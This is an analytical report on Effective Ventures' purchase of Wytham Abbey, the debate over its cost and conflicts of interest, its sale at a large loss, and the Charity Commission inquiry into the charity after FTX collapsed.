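The survey was also a poor guide to the kind of event Wytham could hold. CEA ranked among the most influential organisations, but mostly because of its EA Global and EAGx conferences, which were far too large for a manor house. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian group that ran residential workshops, was closer to what Cotton-Barratt planned, but it ranked in a second tier, with strong results on some measures and weaker ones on others. The big conferences had influenced people while using rented halls, so the survey was much better evidence for paying for events than for owning a building.

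### How many events the house needed

At a 5 per cent annual return, the £14.9 million tied up in the house could have earned about £745,000 a year elsewhere, or $1 million at the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used for the grant. At Zabel's rental prices, that would cover venues for 10 events at $100,000 each or 33 at $30,000. The house therefore had to replace between 10 and 33 rentals a year to justify the capital, before EV UK paid for staff, heating or repairs to a listed building.

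Supporters of the purchase thought this would be easy to achieve. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, used a Cambridge college's overnight rates to estimate that a three-night workshop for 100 people would cost £60,000. Weekly workshops would then cost £3 million a year, so the house would pay for itself in five years. But Cotton-Barratt had been looking for houses with 20 or more bedrooms and common rooms for about 40 people. At the same rates, a workshop for 40 people would cost £24,000 and 50 such workshops a year would cost £1.2 million, so the house would take more than 12 years to pay for itself, even if it were full almost every week.

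Lightcone, a Californian organisation that supports AI safety researchers, had made a similar purchase. It had been paying about $1.5 million a year for 14,000 square feet of office space in Berkeley. It then borrowed $20 million to buy and renovate a hotel there, and expected to pay about the same each year, including interest and upkeep, for 21,000 square feet indoors and a large garden. Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone, thought the purchase of Wytham was plausible but said the financial case was less obvious. Lightcone was replacing a large existing monthly bill, whereas much of Wytham's benefit depended on events that did not yet exist.

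### Whether a cheaper building would have served

Besides Wytham Abbey, Cotton-Barratt visited two cheaper houses. These three country houses were the only properties he had found for sale with at least 20 bedrooms within about 50 minutes of Oxford. The other two cost around £6 million and £9 million, but each needed work that would have cost millions and probably taken years. They were also smaller, at about 20,000 square feet, and each had only one room that could hold as many as 40 people, which guests would have needed for both meals and workshop sessions.

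These are good reasons to choose Wytham over the other two houses, but weaker reasons to buy any of the three. If the £6 million house had needed £3 million of work, it would still have tied up £5.9 million less than Wytham. At Zabel's prices, that sum would rent venues for 79 to 263 events, more than enough to keep a programme going while builders finished the house. Cotton-Barratt answered that a seller may not get renovation money back, because the next owner may want something different. So his preference for a finished house depended partly on its resale price.

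Other critics preferred sites further from Oxford. One suggested Luton, Milton Keynes or Stevenage, where a plain building would have cost far less and London was less than an hour away. The programmer Edward Kmett, who had experience of CFAR's workshops in California, replied that CFAR had a venue a couple of hours from Berkeley, but the journey was such a nuisance that organisers used it only for events of four or five days. The distance also made it harder for senior researchers to drop in for an afternoon, and meeting them was a large part of why newcomers came.

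Some people objected to the grandeur itself. In *Reflections on Wytham Abbey*, a second long debate on the forum, one critic argued that EV should have taken any building of the same size within 30 kilometres of Oxford that was half as expensive and half as luxurious. The critic suspected that people easily find good reasons to give their own organisation beautiful surroundings. Building 20 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was cheap and ramshackle but famous for the discoveries made there. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller had argued the opposite in the first debate. After attending about 70 academic conferences, he believed that an old and beautiful setting attracted busy people and made them take ideas more seriously, though he admitted that the effect was hard to measure. Neither had evidence that could settle whether the extra millions were worth paying.

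### How much depended on the resale value

If "low millions" meant £3 million, EV UK needed to recover about 80 per cent of the price. The grants also grew to include about £2.4 million for renovation and running costs, which a sale might not return. If it did not, even a small fall in the price would have pushed the net cost past £3 million.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested a rough way to account for the risk that Open Philanthropy might fall out with EV and never benefit from a sale. He gave this an illustrative probability of 10 per cent. If an ordinary resale would lose £2 million and a falling-out would lose £15 million, the expected cost is 0.9 × £2 million plus 0.1 × £15 million, or £3.3 million. On these numbers the argument still holds, because the cost remains in the low millions.

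Robert Jones, a forum member, thought the whole method was wrong. He argued that Open Philanthropy did not own the house, so it had simply given away £15 million. If the project succeeded, EV UK would keep the house indefinitely and nobody would get the money back. Zabel had already explained that the proceeds of any sale would go to EV and replace grants that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have made. Jones answered that EV might spend the proceeds on something Open Philanthropy would not have funded, or that Open Philanthropy might stop funding EV. Zabel's argument depends on Open Philanthropy continuing to fund EV and being able to cut its later grants by the amount of the proceeds.

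His argument about the risk of owning a single, unusual property was stronger. Few people want to buy a 27,000-square-foot listed manor in any given year, so its price depends far more on individual buyers than the price of an ordinary house does. A critic in *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* likewise warned that EV might find no buyer at the original price. A defender of the purchase there expected EV to recover at least half its money even in the worst market, but it recovered less than that when the house eventually sold for under £6 million.

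Zabel's team was right to count the house as an asset, but it mistakenly treated the amount it could recover from a resale as fairly safe when that was one of the least certain figures in the calculation. By December 2022 Zabel had written that she would want to model the resale in more detail before making a similar grant.

### A trustee on both sides of the grant

Zabel had been on EV's board since July 2019, so she investigated the grant for the funder while serving as a trustee of the charity that would receive it. When a forum member asked about this, she confirmed it and said large funders commonly sat on the boards of organisations they supported. EV did not pay her, and the leaders of both organisations knew about her two roles. She had joined the board partly because she expected each role to help with the other.

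Jack Lewars, who had worked in non-profits for 12 years, wrote that he was "astounded". A trustee should want the charity to receive the money, while a grant investigator has to be willing to refuse it. Lewars had submitted at least 200 funding bids, mostly in Britain, and had never come across such an arrangement. He thought Open Philanthropy could easily have avoided the conflict by having another member of staff assess the application. He did not accuse Zabel of bad faith, but he worried that EA organisations routinely accepted conflicts that other charities would have avoided, even just after FTX had shown how much damage weak controls could do.

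Others saw little wrong with it. Big investors often take a seat on a company's board to watch over their money, and a funder may reasonably want the same. A forum member named Jason argued that the conflict was mainly Open Philanthropy's to waive, since the rule against it existed to protect the funder. Zabel had nothing to gain personally and was on the board more or less as the funder's representative. If she had stayed out of the grant decision, Open Philanthropy would have lost the inside knowledge that made her seat useful. Even so, Jason thought Open Philanthropy should have disclosed her two roles from the start.

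This defence works well for Open Philanthropy, which could decide for itself how to protect Moskovitz and Tuna's money, but less well for EV UK, whose trustees had a legal duty to put their own charity first. They needed to ask whether a charity that mostly ran advice services and conferences should own and maintain a fifteenth-century house. Two of them already had strong reasons to say yes, because Cotton-Barratt had proposed the project and Zabel had recommended paying for it. When explaining the purchase, neither said whether they took part when the board considered it. A funder can have a seat on the board without this problem if the other trustees alone decide whether to accept its larger proposals.

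### How the purchase became public

EV did little to announce the house, though it did not hide it. A brief notice on 2 August 2022 described Wytham Abbey as a project under development that would become a workshop venue. Six days later The New Yorker published Gideon Lewis-Kraus's profile of MacAskill, which mentioned "a palatial estate near Oxford" as an example of the movement spending its new wealth on itself. Jeroen Willems, a member of the movement, read the article but paid no attention to the sentence.

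In early December, Émile Torres, a philosopher and one of the movement's fiercest critics, posted about the house on Twitter. Willems was shocked, and asked on the EA Forum why the charity had bought it. The post drew well over a hundred comments. Elsewhere, critical posts collected thousands of likes, and members said friends and relatives were messaging them about the house. Willems later wrote that he had judged the purchase too quickly and no longer had a strong opinion.

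Many people called the house a castle. Defenders pointed out that it had no fortifications, and British members added that such houses were common in the countryside and many were already conference centres. Another member replied that if they had to debate the definition of a castle, they had already lost the argument about appearances.

The more serious objection was that the money could have done more good elsewhere. EA had made its name by comparing charities in this way. At $5,000 to save a life, a figure critics used, the purchase price of about $20 million would have saved some 4,000 people. Defenders replied in *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* that Open Philanthropy could afford to do both. They said it had for years had enough money to give the best malaria charities everything they could use, but had chosen to keep some back for other reasons, so the house had not deprived anyone of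 a mosquito net. Cotton-Barratt added that the donor had given the money only for this project. But Jones pointed out that EV could sell the house whenever it decided the money would do more good elsewhere, so keeping it was also a choice.

Members were also angry that they had learned about the purchase from a hostile tweet. Cotton-Barratt had planned to announce the venue when it was ready to take applications, and felt it would be "a bit gauche" to do so earlier. Open Philanthropy usually tried to publish its grants within three months of the first payment, but it had a backlog and had still not published this one more than seven months after the purchase. One member replied that a charity should explain its biggest decisions before anyone criticises them, because chance largely determines which ones outsiders notice. Willems had proposed that EV publish a detailed calculation for every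 expense above $500,000, but most of those who voted on the idea disagreed. Opponents of such rules thought they would take too much staff time.

EA members disagreed about whether appearances should have affected the decision. Cotton-Barratt had been "a little nervous" about them but believed people should do what is good rather than what looks good. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, agreed. He argued that people respect those who state their views plainly and distrust those who manage their image. Others answered that a movement that depends on attracting people and donors has to consider the harm of losing them. If bad publicity made one person with $10 billion 0.1 per cent less likely to give it away, the expected loss would be $10 million. Nanda replied that some donors might equally be drawn to a movement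 that ignored its public image, so the same calculation could produce an expected gain.

Zabel accepted part of the criticism. Her colleagues had discussed how the purchase would reflect on Open Philanthropy but had not talked enough about how it would reflect on everyone else, and she called this a mistake on her part. She had thought of the house as a resource for people working on existential risk, without considering enough how much it would look like an EA project when its legal owner was called the Centre for Effective Altruism. She still believed funders should rarely reject a good grant because of how it might look.

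Jan Kulveit, who chaired the Czech non-profit that sponsored the Hostačov project, thought the argument was out of proportion. He had seen the list of possible venues and visited one of them, and he considered the search competent. In *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* he compared the critics to a committee that hurries through the plans for a nuclear reactor and then argues for hours about a bicycle shed, because the shed is easier to understand. He thought few people could judge the decisions about AI research on which billions of dollars depended, while anyone could have an opinion about a manor house. His opponents replied that this was a good reason to discuss the house, because most members could not check a funder's judgement about AI research but could check its judgement about a building if they had the figures. EV had still not published its costings.

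## The closure and sale of Wytham Abbey

EV UK held workshops at Wytham Abbey for about two years, until the end of April 2024. By then Open Philanthropy had concluded that the events were worth less to it than they cost to run, and had asked EV to sell the house. The sale took 18 months and raised £6 million, about 40 per cent of the purchase price.

### Two years of events

Much of the early work went into making the house usable. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) lists repairs to the electrics, heating, drainage and fire safety systems. The project also hired a manager, a house manager, a chef and someone to run events. Savills, the estate agent that later marketed the house, dates the planning permission for a research and residential conference centre to July 2023, 15 months after the purchase.

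The house hosted about 30 workshops and conferences in the year to June 2023, and the project aimed for about 40 the following year. It held about 20 before closing, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). That makes about 50 events, not counting any in the first three months after the purchase.

It is unclear how many of the workshops concerned AI. One critic found only 11 workshops on the project's website. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, ran a four-day workshop with Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. CSER's *Pluralisms in Existential Risk Studies* describes the workshop, which covered how researchers gather evidence about threats to humanity's survival, and the ethics and governance of those threats.

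At least one retreat dealt with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In 2023 Jan Kulveit's research group, ACS, brought alignment researchers together with specialists in active inference, a theory of how living things perceive and act by trying to reduce surprise. Kulveit thought the retreat had attracted some of the best people from both fields, and that being near Oxford had helped.

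### Open Philanthropy's evaluation

Max Daniel, who evaluated the project for Open Philanthropy, later explained his reasoning on the EA Forum. He first compared the running costs, leaving aside the money tied up in the building, with his estimate of what Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay for the benefits of past events. He found that the running costs were clearly higher.

Whether the project merited funding depended on Open Philanthropy's funding bar, which had risen after FTX collapsed. Daniel wrote that the project would have comfortably passed the bar used before November 2022. For example, a year of events might cost £1 million and do as much good as Open Philanthropy once expected from £1.5 million. If it now expects twice as much good per pound, the same events are worth only £750,000 to it, and it should stop funding them.

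Daniel gave no figures, but the accounts allow a rough check. Without depreciation, which I take to be about £150,000 a year, the house cost some £1.84 million to run in the year to June 2023, or £61,000 an event. The next year it cost £964,000, or £48,000 an event. Zabel had put the price of renting a venue at $30,000 to $100,000 (roughly £22,000 to £75,000). So even excluding the cost of the building itself, an event at Wytham cost about as much as renting a venue, although the Wytham figure includes staff and probably food, which a renter might pay for separately.

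Daniel then asked whether the project was likely to improve. He saw reasons to expect both lower costs and better events, and found this question much less clear-cut. The number of bedrooms and bathrooms limited which events the house suited. Some organisations also did not want to be associated with it, though several of these worried more about being associated with effective altruism in general. This was the main way public relations entered his analysis. He ranked it among his ten most important considerations but not in the top three.

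Another donor might still have paid the running costs, so Daniel separately considered whether EV should keep the building. He compared the likely growth in its value with the returns on other investments, and included the rent EV was giving up by not renting it out. He concluded that no realistic amount of outside funding could make up for the cost of leaving so much capital in the house, and recommended a sale.

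EV's board made the final decision on the sale in March 2024. It had agreed with Open Philanthropy before the purchase that Open Philanthropy could ask for a sale but not require one. Refusing would still have been difficult, because Open Philanthropy provided £14.4 million of EV UK's £31.7 million income that financial year and the house had no other major funder.

### Berger's regret

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, had been its co-chief executive when it made the grant. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) did not think it a serious problem that the grant now fell below the bar. He thought that if a funder's grants all still look good after its expected money halves, it was probably spending too cautiously before.

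He regretted not objecting at the time. He had left the decision to others because he judged that the purchase posed no great risk to Open Philanthropy itself. He had not foreseen that the house would become "a symbol of EA hypocrisy and self-servingness" and hurt many people and organisations that had nothing to do with it. He still wanted Open Philanthropy to make bets that could fail embarrassingly, but he now wanted a stricter standard for spending that might look extravagant and harm a wider community.

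Oliver Habryka of Lightcone took this as a sign that reputation had really driven the sale. He said Open Philanthropy staff had told him they now gave much more weight to appearances. He doubted that a favourable cost calculation would have prevented the sale, and feared that funders were showing any large enough online mob that it could shut down a useful project.

Berger's regret does not prove this, because he was writing about the decision to buy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had proposed the purchase, pointed out that most of the reputational damage had probably already happened by 2024. Someone could wish Open Philanthropy had never bought the house and still want to keep it if the events were good enough.

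Daniel's account is partly consistent with Habryka's suspicion. If the numbers had looked better, he would have spent more time on the wider effects on reputation, which he guessed would have counted moderately strongly against the house. He also expected Open Philanthropy's leaders to be more likely than usual to reject a renewal, which probably reduced the time he spent looking for ways to rescue the project. Given the higher bar, the running costs were reason enough to stop. It is much less certain whether a better result would have kept the house open, and Daniel did not claim to know.

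### The case for keeping the house

Kulveit thought keeping the house might have been the better choice. He disclosed that he had organised or attended several events there, had friends on every side of the dispute, and led an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded. He observed that hardly anyone criticised groups for renting venues, even when the rented venues cost more per person. He thought this suggested that the critics cared more about what the house symbolised than about what events cost.

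He also liked the building, which was old and quirky, like an Oxford college. A recent EA conference near San Francisco had been held in a huge, artificially lit hall with rows of identical black tables, and he found it dystopian. Others who attended thought the venue comfortable and suitable.

Cotton-Barratt argued that the venue would have become more valuable with time. The team had been improving its procedures and finding stronger people to lead workshops, and he expected the supply of good events to grow with the movement. His best guess was that continued funding would have looked unwise by 2026 but quite wise by the early 2030s. He acknowledged that he could easily be wrong, that Open Philanthropy might reasonably use a stricter test, and that rapid progress in AI complicated any plan that needed a decade to produce results. He also thought the project was less attractive than when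 EV bought the house.

Habryka proposed only that the house keep hosting events until a buyer appeared. EV's money would be tied up in the house whether it was full or empty, so the only extra cost would be running it. Buyers of such properties often wait six months to move in, so he did not expect existing bookings to deter them.

The accounts partly support this argument. The last 20 events cost £964,000. Keeping the house empty for the same ten months would have cost around £230,000, judging by what EV later spent on upkeep. The difference is about £37,000 an event, well within the range for renting a venue. But using the house saved money only on events that someone would otherwise have paid to hold elsewhere, and Daniel had concluded that, at the new bar, many of the benefits were not worth their running costs.

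The argument also concerned morale. One forum member suspected that people running local groups had resented the house staying open while their own budgets shrank, and that having to defend it had made some of them less effective. Nobody appears to have measured these effects, which would be easy to leave out of a calculation about venues.

### Eighteen months on the market

EV put the house up for sale in May 2024 at about £15 million, close to what it had paid. No buyer came forward at that price. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), property experts then advised the board to change its approach because demand had weakened considerably since 2022. In 2025 EV cut the guide price to £5.95 million, on advice from the estate agent Savills and specialists at another agent, Knight Frank.

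The sale went through on 11 November 2025. EV and the accounts both give the price as £6 million, while Civil Society reported £5.95 million, the same as the guide price. The buyer's name is not public.

The sale took eighteen months, and EV asked for the full price during the first part of that time, so it was not obviously rushed, though some members thought EV had hurried to escape the bad publicity. Habryka had predicted in 2024 that EV would either leave the house empty for a long time or sell it at a very large discount, and EV did both.

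EV said that waiting longer would have meant "implicitly speculating" on the price of country houses when it could put its energy and money into its charitable work. The cost of waiting supports this reasoning. In the year to June 2025, EV moved £280,000 from its central funds to cover the house's running costs, and £6 million invested at 5 per cent would earn another £300,000 a year. Waiting therefore cost about £580,000 a year, so the price had to rise by nearly 10 per cent annually for EV to break even.

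EV also needed the cash. Its free reserves, the money not tied to a project or a building, were only £62,563 in June 2025. A year earlier they had been in deficit by £1.3 million, a shortfall the trustees called temporary because they expected to sell property.

When it announced the closure, EV said it would give the proceeds to high-impact charities. In May 2024 it added that some would go towards its own general costs, since it considered itself such a charity. This was close to the plan Zabel had described in 2022. After the sale, EV repeated that its operations would receive a share but gave no breakdown.

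### What the house cost

The price fell from £14.9 million to £6 million, a loss of £8.9 million or 60 per cent. The accounts show a smaller write-down of £8.6 million, because EV had already charged some depreciation on the building.

Inflation makes the loss larger. If British consumer prices rose by 17 per cent between April 2022 and November 2025, which is roughly right, the purchase price was equivalent to £17.4 million in November 2025 prices. The real loss was about £11.4 million, or 66 per cent.

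The table below compares the house with renting. It assumes 50 events and that the money in the house could have earned 5 per cent a year elsewhere. That return already compensates for inflation, so the table uses the £8.9 million loss rather than the inflation-adjusted one. Running costs exclude depreciation and stop at June 2025.

| Cost | Total | Per event |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the price of the house | £8.9m | £178,000 |
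| Running costs, including repairs and upkeep while closed | £3.5m | £70,000 |
| Investment return given up | £2.9m | £58,000 |
| Total | £15.3m | £306,000 |

Renting venues for 50 events at Zabel's prices would have cost between £1.1 million and £3.7 million. The fall in Wytham Abbey's price alone was more than twice the higher figure. Food and staff would have added to the cost of renting, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

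These figures may overstate the cost somewhat. The accounts record about £1.2 million of further income for the house over its two full years of use, but don't separate organisers' payments from donations. If organisers paid all of it, the total falls to £14.1 million, or £282,000 an event. Including a few uncounted events from spring 2022 would lower the average a little more.

The cost per person is also high. If 40 people attended each event, which is a generous estimate for the size of the house, the 2,000 places cost about £7,650 each. CEA's large conferences cost about $600 per attendee by 2024. A residential workshop should cost more than a day in a conference hall, and it may do more for the people who attend, but it would have to do far more to justify that difference.

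### The forecast of a small loss

Zabel's team had forecast a cost in the low millions, but most of the money was lost.

The forecast would have been reasonable if the house had kept its value. If a buyer had paid the full £14.9 million on the day the project closed, running costs and two years of lost investment returns would have come to about £4.8 million, or £95,000 an event. That is still more than Zabel's highest rental price, so the project needed more events as well as a good resale price, but catering and staff could explain much of the gap.

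Other people were at least as optimistic about the price. A calculation in the forum discussion *Is Wytham Abbey really a bad purchase* assumed that property would gain 2 to 5 per cent a year, which would have made the house worth £16 million to £17.8 million by the time of the sale. The house instead lost about 22 per cent of its value a year. Even after EV announced the closure, one forum member estimated the total cost of the venture at $1 million to $4 million.

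EV blamed the loss on the market for country estates, and interest rates did rise steeply after the purchase. But the sale of Lakeside, a much smaller accommodation building in Oxford, suggests that the market was only part of the problem. EV UK had acquired Lakeside at around the same time, spent about £1.5 million on it, and sold it for £1.2 million, a loss of about 20 per cent. The much larger fall at Wytham probably reflects either a shortage of buyers for such a house or too high a purchase price, but the published figures are not enough to distinguish between the two.

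One bad result does not show that a forecast was foolish. A small chance of a very large loss can still leave the expected cost in the low millions, as in Nanda's calculation. But at even odds of losing £9 million or £2 million, the expected cost would have been £5.5 million. Zabel gave no such probabilities in her published explanation, so it is impossible to tell how seriously her team took the risk of a very large loss.

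I think the forecast's main weakness was that it treated the resale as separate from everything else that might go wrong. Open Philanthropy was most likely to want its money back if funding became scarce, and EV would probably be short of money then too. When this happened, EV had almost no free reserves, was preparing to close, and had little reason to hold an empty manor house for years in the hope of a better offer.

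## The Charity Commission inquiry into Effective Ventures

The Charity Commission was investigating EV UK for most of the time that the charity held workshops at Wytham Abbey. The Commission wanted to know whether the trustees had protected EV UK's money after FTX collapsed, and how they had managed their own connections with FTX. The house did not prompt the inquiry. After 17 months, the Commission concluded that EV UK had weak controls but found no improper conduct. It gave the trustees formal advice and imposed no penalty.

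### What the Commission can do

The Charity Commission is a government department that works independently of ministers. It registers charities in England and Wales and makes sure that trustees follow charity law. It cannot prosecute anyone, so it passes suspected crimes to the police. It does not regulate EV US.

Section 46 of the *Charities Act 2011* allows the Charity Commission to open a formal investigation, called a statutory inquiry, into almost any charity. According to its *Statutory inquiries into charities*, the Commission may do this because it suspects misconduct or mismanagement, needs legal powers that only an inquiry provides, or wants to protect public trust in charities. It can open an inquiry even if the trustees are already cooperating, and doing so is not a finding that they did wrong.

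The Act does not define misconduct or mismanagement, so the Commission uses its own definitions. Misconduct is any act or failure to act that the person knew, or ought to have known, was criminal, unlawful or improper. Mismanagement is any act or failure to act, even an entirely innocent one, that may lead to the misuse of a charity's resources, including its reputation, or put the people it helps at risk. In cases of doubt, trustees have to show that they met their duties, so poor records can count against them.

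| Measure | What it does | What the Commission needs first | Used on EV UK? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information order | Makes trustees, banks, auditors and others hand over documents or answer questions | An open inquiry | Yes, several times |
| Formal advice | Tells trustees how to run the charity better | No finding against anyone | Yes, on 3 January 2024 |
| Official warning | Warns a trustee or charity about past conduct | A breach of duty, or other misconduct or mismanagement | No |
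| Temporary protection | Freezes accounts, restricts payments, suspends trustees for up to two years or installs an interim manager | Misconduct or mismanagement, or a need to protect the charity's property | No |
| Removal | Permanently removes a trustee or employee | Misconduct or mismanagement, and a need to protect the charity's property | No |
| Disqualification | Bars a person from being a trustee | Conditions set out in the Act | No |

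A threat to a charity's money can therefore be enough for the Commission to freeze its bank account. To remove a trustee on these grounds, the Commission must also find misconduct or mismanagement and show that the trustee was responsible for it, contributed to it, or knew about it and did nothing. In rare cases the Commission can order a charity to close.

### From the first report to the last

EV UK reported FTX's collapse to the Commission on 19 November 2022, eight days after the bankruptcy. It disclosed that it held £3.3 million and a further $300,000 from FTX and related organisations, and that two of its trustees had links to them. When the Commission asked for more information, the trustees replied on 2 December that they had excluded anyone with an actual or apparent conflict of interest from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy. The Commission opened its inquiry on 19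 December.

The Charity Commission announced the inquiry about six weeks later. Civil Society's *Commission probes charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2023) reports that the Commission said there was no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees at that time. Effective Ventures (2023) said that it did not need FTX's money to keep operating, and that the Commission had confirmed the charity had reported the incident properly.

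Howie Lempel became EV UK's interim chief executive five days after the bankruptcy. In *Regulatory inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*, he told the movement's members that the decision had not particularly surprised him, given the scale of FTX's failure, the money EV UK had received and the potential for conflicts of interest. He also named the two trustees with links to FTX, Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill.

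The Commission set out to examine the risk to EV UK's assets and how the trustees governed the charity, including their relationships with funders. It could widen the inquiry if other problems emerged, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UK regulator probes charity for links to crypto platform FTX*. On 12 February 2023 EV UK filed a second serious incident report, about a past safeguarding matter unrelated to FTX, and the Commission considered that too.

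The inquiry also delayed EV UK's accounts for the year to June 2022. The Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns Effective Ventures Foundation* shows that they arrived on 6 October 2023, 159 days late. In the forum discussion *Why have CEA Effective Ventures Foundation not filed*, someone from the charity said it first had to resolve some issues connected with the inquiry. Until then, the latest available accounts ended in June 2021, before EV UK received any of this money from FTX's foundation or bought Wytham Abbey.

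The Commission gave its formal advice on 3 January 2024. It published its report and closed the inquiry on 22 May 2024.

### How the trustees protected the money

The Charity Commission found that the trustees had acted quickly and met their legal duties after FTX collapsed. They had set aside the £3.3 million and the $300,000 so that no project could spend the money. Projects that had been counting on FTX raised money elsewhere or cut their plans.

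The trustees also needed protection from the criminal law, because FTX might have given them money stolen from its customers. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, anyone who suspects that money comes from crime can commit an offence by dealing with it, even to return it. EV UK therefore asked for and obtained a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency. This protects the person who handles the money from a money-laundering charge over the transaction they reported, but it does not establish that the money came from a lawful source or settle who owns it.

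The sums were large, but EV UK's accounts support its statement that it could manage without FTX. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2023) puts its net current assets at £25.4 million, so £3.3 million was about 13 per cent of them. The trustees calculated that even if FTX's estate made a claim, the charity's reserves would still cover about six months of operating costs.

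EV UK later repaid about £3.3 million in a settlement with the estate. The trustees took independent legal advice and told the Commission afterwards. The Commission had no part in the negotiations, so its praise for the way the trustees protected the money is not evidence that they agreed to repay the right amount.

### Two trustees with links to the donor

Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation while a trustee of EV UK. MacAskill, also a trustee, was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's Future Fund. The Charity Commission found that it was not always clear whether they were acting for EV UK or for the foundation.

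EV UK's governing document contained rules on conflicts of interest, but the charity had not trained trustees or staff to recognise, report or deal with conflicts. Until October 2022, a month before FTX failed, it did not require trustees to disclose possible conflicts when they joined. The Commission said this had exposed the charity to risk, but it found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict over the FTX Foundation's money, or of any trustee acting against EV UK's interests.

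EV UK had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest, but it had apparently managed them all. One likely reason is that the board had only a handful of members, who would have known where Beckstead worked. The money also flowed from the foundation to EV UK, so the charity would have gained if Beckstead had favoured it.

However, a charity without a formal process may leave few records of how it handled conflicts. The Commission did not describe the board's minutes or explain how the trustees decided to accept any particular grant. Its investigators, who had legal powers to demand documents, found no evidence of a badly handled conflict, but this is weaker evidence that the trustees handled every decision well.

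EV UK's lack of training is consistent with a wider problem of trustees not recognising conflicts of interest. This is the cause of most unmanaged conflicts, according to the Charity Commission's *Unmanaged conflicts of interest increase risk of financial abuse in charities*, and relatively few come from deliberate wrongdoing.

### When a trustee runs the donor's foundation

Beckstead's position is an example of a conflict of loyalty, which occurs when a trustee's responsibility to another person or organisation could influence a decision, even if the trustee gains nothing personally. The Charity Commission's *Identifying and managing conflicts of interest in a charity* lists a trustee's employer among the usual causes.

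The Future Fund's $1 million grant to Non-Trivial, EV UK's programme for teenagers, shows how such a conflict could arise. Beckstead led the Future Fund and was also a trustee of EV UK. EV UK's accounts show that Non-Trivial's fund received £823,175 in the year to June 2022. This was roughly what $1 million was worth that summer, so most or all of it was probably this grant.

As head of the fund, Beckstead would want to make sure Non-Trivial used the money as agreed, and perhaps to stop paying if it did badly. As a trustee, he would want EV UK to receive the whole sum with few conditions. These aims are easy to reconcile when both sides like the project. The conflict becomes serious if another trustee asks whether FTX is a safe donor, or whether EV UK should hire staff based on FTX's promises. Beckstead would know more about the foundation than anyone else on the board, but he would also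 have the strongest reason to defend it.

Under the guidance in force at the time, Beckstead should have told the other trustees about his job and declared it again before they discussed the grant. They would then have decided how far he could take part. If they thought the conflict carried little risk, and EV UK's articles allowed it, he could have taken part in the decision. He should have withdrawn if the decision was risky or controversial, or if his job could appear to affect his judgement significantly. He could have answered questions before leaving, but could not have used confidential information from EV UK to help the foundation. The minutes should have recorded the conflict, whether he left, and how the others decided what was best for the charity.

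Requiring new trustees to disclose their interests would probably not have caught this conflict, because Beckstead and MacAskill were already on the board when the Future Fund launched in February 2022. Beckstead's latest term had begun in July 2021, and MacAskill had been a trustee since the charity's early days. EV UK needed existing trustees to declare new roles as they took them on, and the guidance recommended a regularly updated register of interests for this purpose.

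The Commission has since tightened this guidance. The law firm Withers, in *Charity Commission issues updated guidance on conflicts of interest* (2026), wrote that a trustee with a minor conflict of loyalty may now stay in the meeting but may not take part in the decision. Under the new guidance, Beckstead could have listened to the discussion of Non-Trivial's grant but not helped to approve it. Withers thought this might be too strict for some minor conflicts, and noted that some charities' own rules are less strict.

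### From exclusion to resignation

The conflict became much more serious when FTX went bankrupt. EV UK now had to decide what to do with money from a foundation that Beckstead had run, and whether to resist if the estate asked for it back. The Charity Commission's guidance includes a similar example, in which a charity is in a significant dispute with an organisation whose governing body includes one of the charity's trustees. The Commission said the charity's board might decide to remove the conflict, most likely by asking that trustee to resign.

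EV UK instead kept Beckstead and MacAskill on the board and excluded them from decisions about FTX. The guidance allowed this, but advised trustees who did so to consider getting independent advice and appointing new trustees without conflicts. EV UK took independent legal advice, but finding new trustees took longer.

When FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures had five trustees, and only the three besides Beckstead and MacAskill could deal with the charity's most urgent problem. That number fell to two for part of spring 2023, until another trustee joined on 23 May. The Commission's guidance had warned that when trustees must often withdraw, a charity loses useful advice and may struggle to find enough people to make a valid decision.

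Beckstead resigned on 23 August 2023, and MacAskill left later that year. EV explained that FTX's collapse had affected so much of the board's work that excluding the two men from decisions about the collapse also kept them out of many others. MacAskill had meant to stay until the charity found replacements, but recruitment was slow.

One member of the movement asked why Beckstead had stayed on the board for nine months if he could do so little. This was a fair criticism of EV UK's recruitment. An earlier resignation would not have helped much by itself, though, because the same two or three trustees would still have had to make the decisions about FTX until the charity recruited new ones.

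### Financial controls and safeguarding

The Charity Commission also found that EV UK had financial policies but had not followed or regularly reviewed them as its income grew. It had no dedicated finance team until 2022. EV UK spent £14.1 million in the year to June 2021, including £8.4 million in grants to other organisations and individuals, and £37.5 million the next year.

The Commission did not say which policies EV UK had broken, and it did not identify any missing money. EV UK's auditors approved its 2022 accounts without reservations and had no complaints about its record-keeping. This is consistent with the Commission's findings, because auditors mainly check whether a charity's accounts are accurate, and they can be accurate even if staff have sometimes ignored the rules for approving spending.

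EV UK had begun to improve before FTX failed. It hired a staff lawyer in July 2022 and had planned to review its governance and board in the last quarter of that year. By the end of the inquiry, the Commission considered that the charity had fixed its weak financial controls.

The second serious incident report concerned a safeguarding incident in the wider effective altruism community. It involved a former trustee and took place before that person joined EV UK's board. The Charity Commission found that the trustees had investigated on their own initiative. The investigation found no pattern of similar incidents within the charity, but concluded that EV UK could handle complaints more clearly. The person named in the report resigned from their position at the charity.

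EV UK then revised its safeguarding policies. The Commission thought they generally followed its guidance but could be stronger, and gave the trustees formal advice about them. Although the inquiry began with FTX, this is the only advice whose subject the Commission described in its report.

### EV's claim of "no wrongdoing"

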